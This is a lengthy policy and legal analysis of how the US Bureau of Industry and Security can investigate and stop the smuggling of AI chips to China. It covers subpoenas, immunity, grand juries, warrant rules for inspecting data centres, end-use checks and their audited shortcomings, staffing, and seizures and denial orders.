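Bank records can show who was behind a purchase, as the payments allegedly did in the ALX Solutions case, though they contain no serial numbers. The Right to Financial Privacy Act limits how federal agencies get individuals' bank records. If BIS subpoenas a smuggler's personal account records, it generally has to notify the smuggler first and allow time for an objection, unless a court lets it delay the notice. The Act doesn't protect companies, so BIS doesn't have to notify a shell company.

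When investigators want to know who is renting the chips in a data centre, the Stored Communications Act restricts what companies that provide computing to the public can give the government. BIS can use an administrative subpoena to get a customer's name, address, payment details, connection times and network addresses. Agents generally need a search warrant to read the customer's stored files. The subscriber details may show that a Chinese company paid to use the chips, but they probably won't show what it trained on them.

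### Would a court enforce the subpoena?

The tests come mostly from three Supreme Court cases, none about exports. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers refused to give wage records to a Labor Department official. The Court held that the official didn't need a pending charge or probable cause, the evidence a judge requires before issuing a search warrant. But the investigation had to have a lawful purpose, the records had to be relevant, and the official had to specify them adequately without asking for too much.

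In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency can investigate out of "official curiosity" if it has authority over the subject, its demand isn't too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to report on whether they were obeying an earlier court decree, without any evidence that they weren't. The producers called this a fishing expedition, and the Court ruled against them even assuming they were right.

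In *United States v. Powell* (1964), tax officials wanted to re-examine a laundry company's records, and the U.S. Supreme Court again refused to require probable cause. Officials had to show that they had a legitimate purpose, that the records might be relevant to it, that they had followed their own procedures, and that they didn't already have the information. The recipient could still defeat the demand by proving that officials had made it for an improper purpose, such as harassment or pressure to settle another dispute.

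#### A year of serial numbers

Suppose a California distributor sold 2,500 eight-chip servers in 2025. BIS has learned that about 40 of them reached China but doesn't know which ones. It subpoenas records showing the serial number, buyer, date and delivery address of every server sold that year.

The distributor might object that it sold nearly all of the servers to American customers, so they were never exports. The publishers in *Oklahoma Press* similarly argued that the wage law didn't apply to newspapers, and the Court let the official collect evidence on that point before anyone decided it. BIS could also point to Operation Gatekeeper, in which the chips allegedly went to American warehouses first, so the trail would have started with domestic sales.

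The distributor might also object that 2,460 of the 2,500 servers are irrelevant. That objection would probably fail, because BIS can't tell which 40 it wants until it has seen the rest. Courts judge relevance by the subject of the investigation, and the Ninth Circuit lets an agency define that subject in quite general terms. A sworn statement from the investigating official is normally enough to make the agency's initial case.

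BIS has specified the records clearly enough by naming a product, a year and four details. A demand for "all documents relating to AI chips" would be much easier to challenge. BIS also does not already have the information. It can look up export declarations, but domestic sales may not have them, and the usual declaration identifies a type of product rather than each unit.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) restated the rule in January that a subpoena must be limited enough in scope that compliance isn't unreasonably burdensome. If the distributor's sales software stores the serial numbers, exporting them might take an hour. If a clerk has to open 2,500 scanned packing lists at five minutes each, the job takes about 208 hours, or five working weeks. Even then, a judge would probably order production because these servers sold for hundreds of millions of dollars,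 and might let the distributor deliver records of the most suspicious sales first.

The distributor should raise all this with BIS before going to court. The salt producers in *Morton Salt* had never asked the agency to narrow its demand, and the Court refused to consider whether it was excessive.

BIS would very likely win on these facts, but it might still not get the serial numbers. The subpoena power covers "books, records, and other writings", so it doesn't clearly oblige a company to create a list it never had. BIS could argue that "any other information" in paragraph (a)(2) allows it to demand written answers. The reports required in *Morton Salt* offer some support, though the statute in that case expressly authorised them. Even if the argument succeeded, a company could not report serial numbers that no one had recorded.

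BIS could in principle send the same subpoena to every American distributor each year and build a rough chip registry from the answers. *Morton Salt* suggests BIS wouldn't need to suspect any of them of breaking the law. But the Court warned that a demand can be too sweeping, and judges might see an annual subpoena to a whole industry as a reporting rule that BIS ought to issue openly as a regulation. The answers would also be months old by the time BIS had compared them.

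#### Bad faith

A distributor is unlikely to prove that BIS acted in bad faith by pointing only to the government's hostility to chip sales to China. In *QueerDoc*, the clinic cited the administration's declared aim of ending the kind of care the clinic provided. Two of the three judges held that this public opposition didn't make the subpoena improper. The third would have let the district judge's finding of bad faith stand, so the point is still arguable elsewhere.

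Tips from competitors are a more practical risk. The Ninth Circuit mentions an older ruling that a subpoena may be improper if the entire motivation for the investigation came from an informant pursuing its own business interests. BIS would be wise to check a competitor's tip against other evidence before it sends a subpoena.

Some recipients can challenge a subpoena in court before the government tries to enforce it. In April 2026 the Supreme Court let a nonprofit immediately challenge a subpoena for its donors' names, because the demand itself could scare donors off (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*). That ruling rests on the freedom of association, which probably doesn't cover a list of people who bought servers.

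### Self-incrimination and immunity

The Fifth Amendment protects people, but not companies, from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. A company has to produce its records even if they prove its guilt, and *Oklahoma Press* confirms that an officer who holds those records can't refuse on the ground that they would incriminate the officer. This matters for chip smuggling because resellers and front companies are usually corporations. A trader who does business in their own name, however, may be able to refuse if the act of handing over papers would itself be incriminating.

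Individuals can also claim the privilege against self-incrimination when BIS wants them to testify. Under section 4820(g), they must still answer, but anyone who "specifically claims" the privilege gets the immunity in section 6002 of the federal criminal code. Prosecutors then can't use the compelled testimony, or evidence derived from it, against that person. They can still prosecute the person for lying in the testimony.

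Suppose BIS compels a distributor's sales manager to testify. The manager claims the privilege, has to answer anyway, and names a warehouse in Nevada where agents then find 300 servers waiting to leave for China. Prosecutors can use the testimony and the servers against the distributor and the buyer, but not against the manager, who may have arranged the scheme, unless they prove they learned of the warehouse from an independent source.

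Prosecutors who charge someone after compelling their testimony or records under immunity must prove that their evidence came from independent sources. The Supreme Court placed this burden on them in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), and it is hard to meet. In *United States v. Hubbell* (2000), a man had produced 13,120 pages of documents under immunity, and the Court held that prosecutors couldn't bring new charges based on what they learned from them. Oliver North's Iran-Contra convictions were also set aside on appeal, because trial witnesses might have drawn on the immunised testimony he had given to Congress on television.

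It isn't entirely clear when the immunity begins. Normally an agency needs the Attorney General's approval before it orders someone to testify under immunity. Section 4820(g) refers only to section 6002, not to the section that requires this approval, so a witness could argue that claiming the privilege is enough to gain immunity. An investigator who treats the interview as routine might then immunise the main suspect by accident.

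For this reason BIS should get the company's records first and talk to prosecutors before it compels any individual to speak. If it has to question a suspect urgently, it should first make a dated record of the evidence it already has, so that prosecutors can later show a judge what it had before the questioning. When the priority is to recover chips before they leave the country, giving a minor participant immunity may still be worthwhile.

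### Who else can see the records

Companies worry that their customer lists and prices will leak. Section 4820(h) bars BIS from publicly releasing records from investigations, licence applications or required reports, and exempts them from freedom-of-information requests. The Commerce Secretary can release them only after deciding that doing so is in the national interest. This protection probably makes companies somewhat more cooperative, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how well BIS follows up its leads.

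Federal officials who obtain information relevant to export enforcement have to share it with the other agencies that enforce the controls, subject to protections for intelligence sources and continuing investigations. Separate restrictions apply to Census and tax information. BIS can also share its records case by case with agencies that have no enforcement role. Carlson and Huneke warn that anything a company tells BIS may reach other regulators, and that the Justice Department or the SEC may open their own cases.

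BIS must also give the records to a congressional committee with jurisdiction over the subject if its chairman or ranking minority member asks, so the minority party can get them without the majority's consent. If a company supplied the information in confidence, the committee can publish it only if the full committee decides that keeping it secret is against the national interest.

Section 4820 imposes no gag order, so a distributor that gets a subpoena about a customer can generally tell the customer. Warning the customer so that it can hide evidence may be a crime, but that is difficult to prove. Investigators who think the chips can still be recovered may do better to find them before sending the subpoena.

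### Suing BIS

A company that thought an agency had overstepped would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts overturn agency decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to law. Section 4821 exempts BIS's actions under ECRA from most of the APA, including all of its provisions on judicial review.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accused FedEx of helping customers break export rules by carrying their parcels, and FedEx settled twice, for $370,000 and then $500,000. In the later case, BIS alleged that FedEx's software flagged a recipient only if the name exactly matched an entry on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties who need a licence to receive controlled goods. FedEx then sued, arguing in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (D.C. Circuit, 2022) that BIS couldn't penalise a carrier that didn't know about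 the violation.

Because of section 4821, FedEx could argue only that BIS had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. Such a claim has three conditions:

- Congress hasn't expressly ruled out all judicial review.
- The company has no other way to get its claim reviewed.
- The agency has plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute.

An ordinary legal mistake isn't enough for this kind of claim to succeed, and the court called it "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate long shot. FedEx lost because ECRA doesn't require knowledge for this kind of civil violation. The court added that judges should defer to the government on national security. In the same year, the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022) applied the same test to a Chinese textile company that sought removal from the Entity List,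 and that company also failed.

Companies can still bring constitutional claims, though FedEx's failed in the district court. Section 4820(c) also gives them a right to a hearing before a judge enforces a subpoena. A distributor that refuses a subpoena therefore gets an ordinary court hearing under the *Morton Salt* test, but a company that BIS puts on the Entity List has almost no chance of winning in court.

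The FedEx decision also gives freight forwarders a strong reason to cooperate, because BIS can fine them for helping a smuggler even if they didn't know what was in the crates. Their records may be their best evidence that they were careful, which BIS considers when it sets the penalty.

### Grand jury subpoenas

Prosecutors can get the same records through a federal grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear the prosecution's evidence in private and decide whether to charge someone with a serious crime. To bring charges, at least 12 members must find probable cause, according to Just Security. The grand jury can also demand documents and testimony, and in practice prosecutors choose what to ask for.

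The legal standard for a subpoena is about as generous as the one for BIS. In *Morton Salt*, the Supreme Court compared an agency's powers to those of a grand jury, which can investigate on suspicion alone. If a company objects that the documents are irrelevant, it has to show there is no reasonable possibility that they will help the investigation. A demand for the California distributor's serial numbers would almost certainly meet that standard.

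Judges sometimes block these subpoenas because prosecutors issued them for an improper purpose. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) gives examples such as seeking evidence for a case prosecutors had already charged and evading the rules for civil lawsuits. *DC Judge Refuses To Wipe DOJ's Powell Subpoena Loss* (Perera, 2026) reports that a federal judge left in place a ruling against subpoenas connected with Jerome Powell, the former Federal Reserve chair.

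A grand jury subpoena is more dangerous to ignore. It already carries the court's authority, so the recipient has to comply or ask a judge to cancel it, and can't wait for the government to sue. A witness who refuses without a good reason can be jailed until the grand jury's term ends, for up to 18 months. Anyone who destroys or falsifies records to obstruct either kind of investigation can be imprisoned for up to 20 years.

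Secrecy is also stricter with a grand jury than with a BIS subpoena. Jurors, prosecutors and the agents who help them may not reveal what happens before the grand jury, though witnesses generally may. Banks would have to warn individual customers before handing over records under a BIS subpoena, but they usually don't have to for a grand jury. That makes a grand jury the better choice when the suspect doesn't yet know about the investigation and could still move the chips.

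Grand jury secrecy may prevent BIS from using the evidence. Its agents can see grand jury material when they help with the criminal case, but they generally need a court order to use it in a civil one. The Supreme Court has limited such orders to civil matters connected with a judicial proceeding, and a BIS penalty hearing before an administrative law judge may not qualify. An exception that lets prosecutors share foreign intelligence with national security officials might cover some facts about a Chinese smuggling network. BIS can share records it collects itself with prosecutors much more easily.

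The Supreme Court's limits on tax summonses may also restrict BIS if it is tempted to collect everything with administrative subpoenas and pass it to prosecutors. The Court held that tax officials may not use civil summonses solely for a criminal investigation, or after they have referred the case for prosecution. The rule may bind BIS less tightly, because it came partly from the wording of the tax code and because section 4820 gives BIS powers of arrest alongside its subpoena power. BIS would still be safer keeping a real civil purpose for its subpoenas, such as finding the chips or imposing a fine, and leaving the rest to the grand jury once prosecutors take over.

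Prosecutors also have more control over immunity. A grand jury witness who claims the privilege against self-incrimination can stay silent unless prosecutors seek an immunity order, so prosecutors are less likely to immunize a suspect by mistake.

A BIS subpoena is usually a better tool than a grand jury subpoena when chips are merely unaccounted for. A grand jury investigates crimes, but a gap in the paperwork may only reflect a late delivery. BIS can demand the delivery records without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

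## Entering sites and inspecting hardware

A delivery receipt can prove that someone at a Malaysian warehouse signed for 40 servers in March, but checking that the servers are still there in June requires a visit. ECRA authorises BIS to carry out "prelicense inspections and post-shipment verifications" abroad, though BIS officers need the host country's consent. In the United States, agents can sometimes enter a site against the owner's wishes, but they usually need a warrant.

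### How an end-use check works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Of these, 54 were pre-licence checks, in which an officer visits a would-be buyer before the goods ship. The rest were post-shipment verifications.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the procedure. It covers goods that might have reached Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, but the steps are the same for AI chips.

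A check starts when a BIS analyst looks through shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky deliveries. Eight analysts chose the Russia-related checks, mostly by hand, from spreadsheets and databases with millions of entries. Most didn't know about or didn't use BIS's guide to picking targets. One searched back 12 months and another five years, so whether an older shipment was considered depended on the analyst. AI chips shipped from Taiwan are even harder to pick out because there is no US export filing.

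Once a supervisor approves the check, the analyst asks the exporter for the licence and its conditions, the air waybill, the invoice and, if possible, photographs of the product. The analyst also notifies the host government, the company or both. The US embassy helps arrange a date for the check.

An export control officer, a BIS official posted to an embassy or consulate, usually makes the visit. For countries outside any officer's area, BIS sends a "Sentinel" team of two special agents from the United States. The visitors have to confirm that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as agreed. With only 40 servers to check in Malaysia, they should compare every serial number with the exporter's list. They should also switch on some of the machines and ask who the customers are. The officer then writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings.

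| Rating | Meaning | What BIS should do next | Russia-related checks, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer has the goods and is using them as agreed | Nothing | 544 |
| Unfavourable | There are signs of diversion or another violation | Add the parties to the Watch List and open an investigative lead | 38 |
| Unverified | The officer couldn't complete the check | Add the parties to the Watch List and consider them for the Unverified List | 94 |

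The internal Watch List triggers extra screening when a listed party appears in a licence application. The public Unverified List names foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS couldn't confirm.

BIS told the auditors that almost 20 percent of these checks had bad results, which it took as proof that the checks work. The rate is some evidence that the analysts were choosing the right places to check. But in 94 of the 132 bad results, the officer never established what had happened, because the company wouldn't cooperate, had no office that could be found or couldn't account for the goods. In a chip case, an "unverified" rating would leave BIS still unable to account for the chip.

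The supervisor who sets the final rating often sees very little of the evidence. The auditors examined 157 checks, including every unfavourable and unverified one, and in 111 of them the case system lacked shipping records or evidence from the visit. Analysts later produced more documents for 79 of these. For seven, they couldn't find anything, not even the trip report. Losing an officer's photographs and notes of serial numbers is a serious failure because they may be the best evidence BIS has if it later wants to fine someone over a missing server.

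### After a bad or refused check

BIS also didn't always follow up on unfavourable or unverified checks. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks had no investigative lead. BIS says a party should go on the Watch List within days, but analysts added the party on time for only 26 of the 94 unverified checks. For others they took up to 706 days, and for 15 they never added the party. One company ignored the request for a visit and turned out to have no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposedly receiving goods. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it, and supervisors blamed staff turnover.

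A company abroad that refuses a check risks its future supply. Exporters must get a signed statement from a buyer on the Unverified List before shipping it goods that need no licence, and they can't use licence exceptions for sales to it. Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, if a host government blocks a check, BIS waits about 60 days before putting the company on the Unverified List and another 60 before moving it to the Entity List. A cloud company that needs new chips every year will take that threat seriously, but a shell company that already has its 40 servers can close within those four months and lose nothing.

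A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covers China and Hong Kong. BIS approved 642 post-shipment verifications there over five fiscal years, while exporters recorded about 9.3 million exports, or one check for every 14,600 exports. That ratio understates coverage, since BIS does not need to inspect most exports. The backlog is more worrying, because auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open and that nobody had made the visit in 23 of those cases.

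BIS's managers learned this from the auditors. Their case system can't send reminders, so a supervisor has to open each file to see whether it is overdue. Half of the other 76 open checks had been open for more than a year, and BIS had failed to put Chinese parties on the Watch List in 13 cases where it should have. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General recommended that supervisors routinely monitor the checks, and BIS agreed. These checks matter more now that BIS considers licences for H200s to China case by case, because a licence condition has little effect if no one checks whether the buyer follows it.

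### Inspecting a data centre in the United States

Investigators may also need to see chips that are supposedly still in the country. In Operation Gatekeeper, the chips allegedly sat in American warehouses before they left. Bureau of Industry and Security rules let agents inspect controlled goods at any location, including the premises of freight forwarders, bonded warehouses and storage facilities, but only if the goods "have been, are being, or are about to be exported" or transferred abroad. Chips in a Virginia data centre whose owner has no plans to ship them anywhere don't seem to fit that wording.

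The same rule makes every inspection subject to the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The rule gives four examples of when agents don't need a warrant: consent, an emergency, a lawful arrest and a search at the border. The border exception helps agents inspect crates in an airport cargo shed. Inland, BIS would mostly depend on consent, which most operators would probably give, since BIS rules on their suppliers' licences.

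Consent is complicated in a shared data centre, where customers keep their own servers in locked cages. The Supreme Court held in *Stoner v. California* (1964) that a hotel clerk couldn't consent to a search of a guest's room. By the same reasoning, a data-centre manager may be able to let agents into the building but not into a customer's cage.

If the operator refuses, the starting point is *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), in which the Supreme Court held that officials need a warrant to force their way into the parts of a business that aren't open to the public. The Court overturned the conviction of a warehouse owner who had been fined $100 for refusing to let a fire inspector in during a routine citywide check. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Court required a warrant even though Congress had expressly authorised workplace-safety inspectors to enter without one. It sided with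 the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm who had turned away an inspector when nobody had complained about the firm. So Congress can't give BIS the power to enter over an operator's refusal just by adding "without a warrant" to ECRA.

"Closely regulated" industries are an exception to the warrant requirement. In the leading case, *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers entered a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law on dismantling cars and asked for the owner's licence and register of vehicles. He had neither. They copied vehicle identification numbers in the yard, ran them through a computer and found that some of the cars were stolen. The Court upheld the search. If data centres were closely regulated in this sense, BIS could similarly copy serial numbers from the racks.

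*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) makes that harder. Motel owners challenged a city law that let police inspect guest registers on demand and made refusal a crime. The Court struck the law down, five votes to four, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. It also refused to treat hotels as closely regulated, noting that it had recognised only four such industries: selling liquor, dealing in guns, mining and running a junkyard. The dissent replied that lower courts had added many more, including pharmacies, nursing homes and barbershops.

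#### Are data centres closely regulated?

The government would have to win several separate arguments, and some are much easier than others.

To inspect data centres under the warrant exception for closely regulated industries, the government would need to show that they are regulated far more heavily than ordinary businesses. The hotels in *Patel* did not qualify, even though they were subject to licensing, taxes and hygiene rules, because the majority thought almost any business would qualify if such rules were enough. Data centres are subject to the same general kind of rules, including building codes, privacy laws and air-quality permits for their diesel generators. Nobody needs a federal licence to install AI chips in Virginia. Export controls are strict, but they mainly govern where the chips go and barely regulate how an American operator runs its data centre.

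The *Patel* majority also asked whether the business is inherently dangerous to the public. The government could point to the use of advanced AI in cyberattacks and weapons design. An operator would answer that most data centres process payrolls and stream films, and that any danger comes from particular customers. The government would probably lose this argument for data centres in general, though a court might find it a close question for the few sites that train the largest models.

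Even for a closely regulated industry, *Burger* sets three more requirements. One is a substantial government interest, and keeping AI chips from China's armed forces easily qualifies.

Warrantless inspection must also be necessary. In *Burger*, the Court accepted that stolen cars and parts pass through a junkyard quickly, so inspections had to be frequent and unannounced. Chips in a data centre usually stay in their racks for years. Removing a thousand of them means disconnecting 125 servers that weigh about 16 tonnes in total, and a judge can often issue a warrant before that could be done. The case for warrantless inspection is stronger at a freight warehouse, where the crates may be on a plane by evening, but the emergency exception could already allow agents to search there without a warrant.

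Finally, the law must limit inspectors roughly as a warrant would. New York confined its junkyard inspections to business hours and to vehicles, parts and records that the law covered. Federal law requires inspectors to visit every underground mine at least four times a year. Section 4820 sets no hours, no schedule and no rule for choosing sites. Congress could add such limits fairly easily, but they wouldn't make running a data centre an inherently dangerous business.

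BIS should assume that it needs a warrant or consent to enter an American data centre. It would have a better case for warrantless inspections of companies that trade in controlled chips for export. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the Supreme Court let a federal agent inspect a gun dealer's locked storeroom without a warrant, partly because the dealer had accepted a federal licence knowing that inspections came with it. An exporter that accepts a BIS licence with an inspection clause would be in a somewhat similar position.

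#### The administrative warrant

Inspectors can get a warrant for a regulatory inspection with much less than the probable cause that agents need for a criminal search warrant. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, decided on the same day as *See*, the Supreme Court held that inspectors can get a warrant if the building falls under reasonable standards for inspecting the area. *Barlow's* applied this to workplaces, where the inspector can show either specific evidence of a violation or that the business was selected under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

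Suppose BIS had a list of 300 American data centres with more than 1,000 controlled chips each, and picked 30 at random every year to inspect. Each warrant application would describe the inspection plan and the random selection, name the data centre and cite the law that allows the inspection. It would also list what the agents meant to do during working hours, such as compare 580 serial numbers with the inventory, switch on some of the servers and copy the receiving log. The judge wouldn't need evidence of wrongdoing at the data centre to issue the warrant.

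BIS can't count on getting an inspection warrant today to check chips at an operator's site. Such a warrant only lets agents carry out an inspection that a law already authorises, and BIS's inspection rule seems to leave out chips that nobody is exporting. ECRA lets BIS agents "execute warrants" but doesn't describe an inspection programme that a judge could approve. If BIS only wants the operator's inventory records, it can use a subpoena, as the *Patel* majority suggested for hotel registers.

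Agents who already suspect smuggling should get a criminal warrant. In *Michigan v. Clifford* (1984), investigators searched a burned house for signs of arson, and four justices wrote that officials whose main aim is to find evidence of a crime need ordinary probable cause. Under *Burger*, officers have more latitude when they come across a crime during a genuine inspection. If an agent picks a site because of a smuggling tip and then describes the visit as routine, the defence would have an easy argument for excluding the serial numbers.

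### How much warning to give

The Supermicro case best illustrates the problem with announced visits. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants staged thousands of dummy servers at a buyer's storage sites to satisfy the manufacturer's auditors, who visited one warehouse in August 2025. They allegedly reused some of the dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. The Justice Department says security cameras filmed one defendant and a broker before that inspection as they unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and put everything back in the manufacturer's boxes.

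They evidently knew that an inspection was coming. An officer who compared stickers with a list might have found every number in place.

Advance notice lets an honest operator have the right engineer on site, print the rack map and get customers' permission to open their cages. The host government may also insist on notice. For a first visit to a large, cooperative company, a week or two of warning probably does little harm and saves the officer a wasted journey.

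A smuggler with a day or two of warning would find it very hard to bring real servers back from China, but could still set out dummies from a back room, where the Supermicro defendants allegedly kept theirs. For catching dummies, the power-on and cryptographic tests that Avellar and Grunewald recommend matter more than arriving early. The cryptographic test would also expose real servers borrowed from another site.

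Random selection also makes inspections harder to prepare for. An operator that knows inspectors come every January only needs to have the chips, or good fakes, on site that month. If each site has a one-in-four chance of a visit every year, the operator can't predict when inspectors will come. Even so, a site whose chips disappeared three years ago would have a 42 percent chance of having had no visit since (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). BIS would lose much of the benefit of random selection if it telephoned sites a week ahead.

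The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, would let the Commerce Department require security measures including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved location. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that these visits must be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are, because otherwise a company can move the evidence first.

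That criticism is right about inspections but perhaps a little hard on the bill. "Periodic" doesn't rule out unannounced visits, so the department could require them in its detailed rules. It could also choose location verification and require no audits. The greater risk is that, because the bill doesn't mention notice, companies would press for a fixed annual appointment and get it. In mid-November negotiators were still considering the measure as part of the annual defence bill, so Congress could add the words "random" or "unannounced".

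In the United States, BIS can still make surprise inspections even if it needs a warrant. The government argued in *Barlow's* that a warrant requirement would remove the element of surprise, and the Court answered that an inspector who is refused entry can get a warrant without the owner being heard and return unannounced. An agent who expects a refusal can get the warrant before the first visit. Abroad, the host government has to know about a visit, so surprise depends on whether it is willing to keep the visit secret from the company.

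### How many inspectors there are

In December 2024 the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations called BIS's enforcement "inadequate at every level" in *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). They blamed Congress for underfunding the agency, and BIS for fining companies too little and letting chipmakers decide for themselves how to comply. BIS's main computer systems dated from 2006. Madhani and Boak (2024) reported in *The U.S. is failing to block China and Russia* that the agency had 11 export control officers for the whole world and that its budget had hardly grown since 2010 after inflation.

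The budget complaint was somewhat overstated. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. Prices rose by about a third over that period, so real funding grew by around half. Much of the new money went to Russia-related work and a new office for technology supply chains.

The numbers have improved since then. Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee. In July, Kessler (2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*) asked Congress for far more, saying enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. The request for the whole agency is $450 million, and Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* reports that it would pay for 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more export control officers.

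| | Late 2024 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS budget | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| of which enforcement | – | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | – | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 11 | 25 | 65 |

The 25 officials abroad are more than double the number in 2024, but fewer than BIS had planned. In June 2025, BIS hoped to increase the number from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

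End-use checks have increased more slowly. Export control officers made over 1,400 in fiscal 2024, according to the text of a House bill on congress.wiki. They made about 88 percent of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, or roughly 1,620, so their total rose by at most 16 percent. With about a dozen officers, each made around 135 checks, or more than one every two working days, including travel and reports. At that pace, an officer can confirm that a small company exists and has the machine it bought. Checking 580 serial numbers in a large data centre would take nearly ten hours even at a minute each. A serious inspection of a company like Megaspeed, which BIS checked in Singapore in June 2025, could take as long as several ordinary visits.

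Other American officials make the remaining 12 percent of checks. Some work for the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that helps American companies sell abroad. In a study of firearms exports, GAO warned that BIS had given these staff no guidance, so it couldn't be confident that they were qualified or impartial. The same concern applies to chips, because these staff may be checking a customer of a company that their office is supposed to help.

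BIS has also become tougher on companies. Kessler said its penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and in February 2026 it settled with the equipment maker Applied Materials for $252 million. These totals depend heavily on a few big cases. A settlement with the software company Cadence made up $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties for 2025. Neither the Cadence case nor the Applied Materials case was about AI chips.

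The computer systems have improved least. In 2026 auditors still found analysts searching by hand, and BIS said new tools depended on funding. A new law requires BIS to report to Congress every year on end-use checks involving companies on the Entity List, although Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* points out that Congress could already request this information.

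Nobody has worked out how many checks would be enough. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General recommended that BIS estimate this for high-risk shipments, and BIS refused, saying that a target would push officers to rush their visits. BIS has a point, because an officer with a quota will prefer visiting ten small offices to visiting one large data centre. But BIS is asking for 40 more people abroad, and without such an estimate it can't say how many more missing chips they would find.

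## Seizures, supply cut-offs and criminal cases

In the Malaysian warehouse example, suppose inspectors find that the 40 servers have gone to China, and the distributor that bought them has another 60 on order from an American server maker. BIS can stop the new order within a day, but it can do very little about the 40 servers already in China. It can still punish the people who moved them, though that takes much longer and requires stronger evidence.

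| Measure | What the government has to show | Time to impose | How long it lasts | Where to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detention | Reasonable suspicion; none for a border search | Hours | Days or weeks | BIS or customs |
| Seizure | Probable cause | Hours, or longer if agents need a warrant | Until return or forfeiture | The agency, then a federal court |
| Forfeiture | A violation is more likely than not | Months or years | Permanent | Federal court |
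| Letter requiring a licence | An unacceptable risk of diversion | A day | Until BIS withdraws it | Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Temporary denial order | An imminent violation | Days | 180 days, renewable | Administrative law judge, then Under Secretary |
| Entity List | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | Weeks or months | Indefinite | The committee that made the listing |
| Civil penalty | A violation is more likely than not | Months or years | A fine, an export ban or both | Administrative law judge, then Under Secretary |
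| Criminal conviction | A wilful violation, beyond reasonable doubt | Years | Up to 20 years in prison per violation | Federal appeals court |

### Taking the chips

The U.S. Code lets BIS detain and seize controlled items, and search vehicles, ships and aircraft that officials believe are carrying illegal exports. Read literally, the law requires that belief only for the searches, so BIS could seize any controlled chip without it. But the Fourth Amendment still applies, so agents need probable cause to keep the chips, and inland they usually need a warrant or consent to reach them. Customs officers also have separate powers over outgoing cargo, which ECRA leaves intact.

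BIS can sometimes stop a shipment that has already left. If officials have reasonable grounds to believe that an export breaks the EAR, they can order the carrier to bring it back, or to unload it on the way and keep it out of local commerce. This power is more useful against sea freight, which can take three weeks to reach Malaysia, than against air freight, which will probably land before BIS has checked the tip.

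The government has to use forfeiture to keep seized chips permanently. It normally has 60 days to notify the owner, who then gets at least 35 days to file a claim. Prosecutors have another 90 days to take the claim to court, so six months can pass before a judge sees the case. An owner who didn't know about the violation can get the chips back. Claimants have to swear that they own the goods, so a smuggler may prefer to lose them. Prosecutors can also ask for forfeiture as part of a criminal case.

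### Cutting off the buyer

BIS can stop the 60 servers on order most quickly by telling the server maker that it now needs a licence to ship them. Trade lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, though BIS can give the instruction by telephone if it confirms it in writing within two working days. BIS doesn't have to prove that anyone has broken a rule. Nvidia received such a letter in August 2022, which stopped its sales of A100s and H100s to China about six weeks before the general controls came out. The seller can appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce, who runs BIS, but can't ship in the meantime.

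The letter binds only the company that receives it, so the distributor could place the same order with a competitor. A temporary denial order names the distributor instead, and once BIS publishes it, nobody may supply the distributor with goods covered by the EAR. The head of BIS's enforcement arm can sign the order without hearing the distributor first if they find it necessary in the public interest to prevent an imminent violation. A violation can count as imminent because it is very likely, even if it isn't expected soon. Past violations help to show this if they were deliberate and covert, but not if they were honest paperwork mistakes.

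A denial order lasts up to 180 days. BIS can renew it, for up to a year at a time if the violations form a pattern, and has kept one in force against the Iranian airline Mahan Air since 2008. On appeal, an administrative law judge has ten working days to recommend a decision, and the Under Secretary then has five to make it. Three weeks is fast for a government appeal, but the distributor can't buy anything while it waits.

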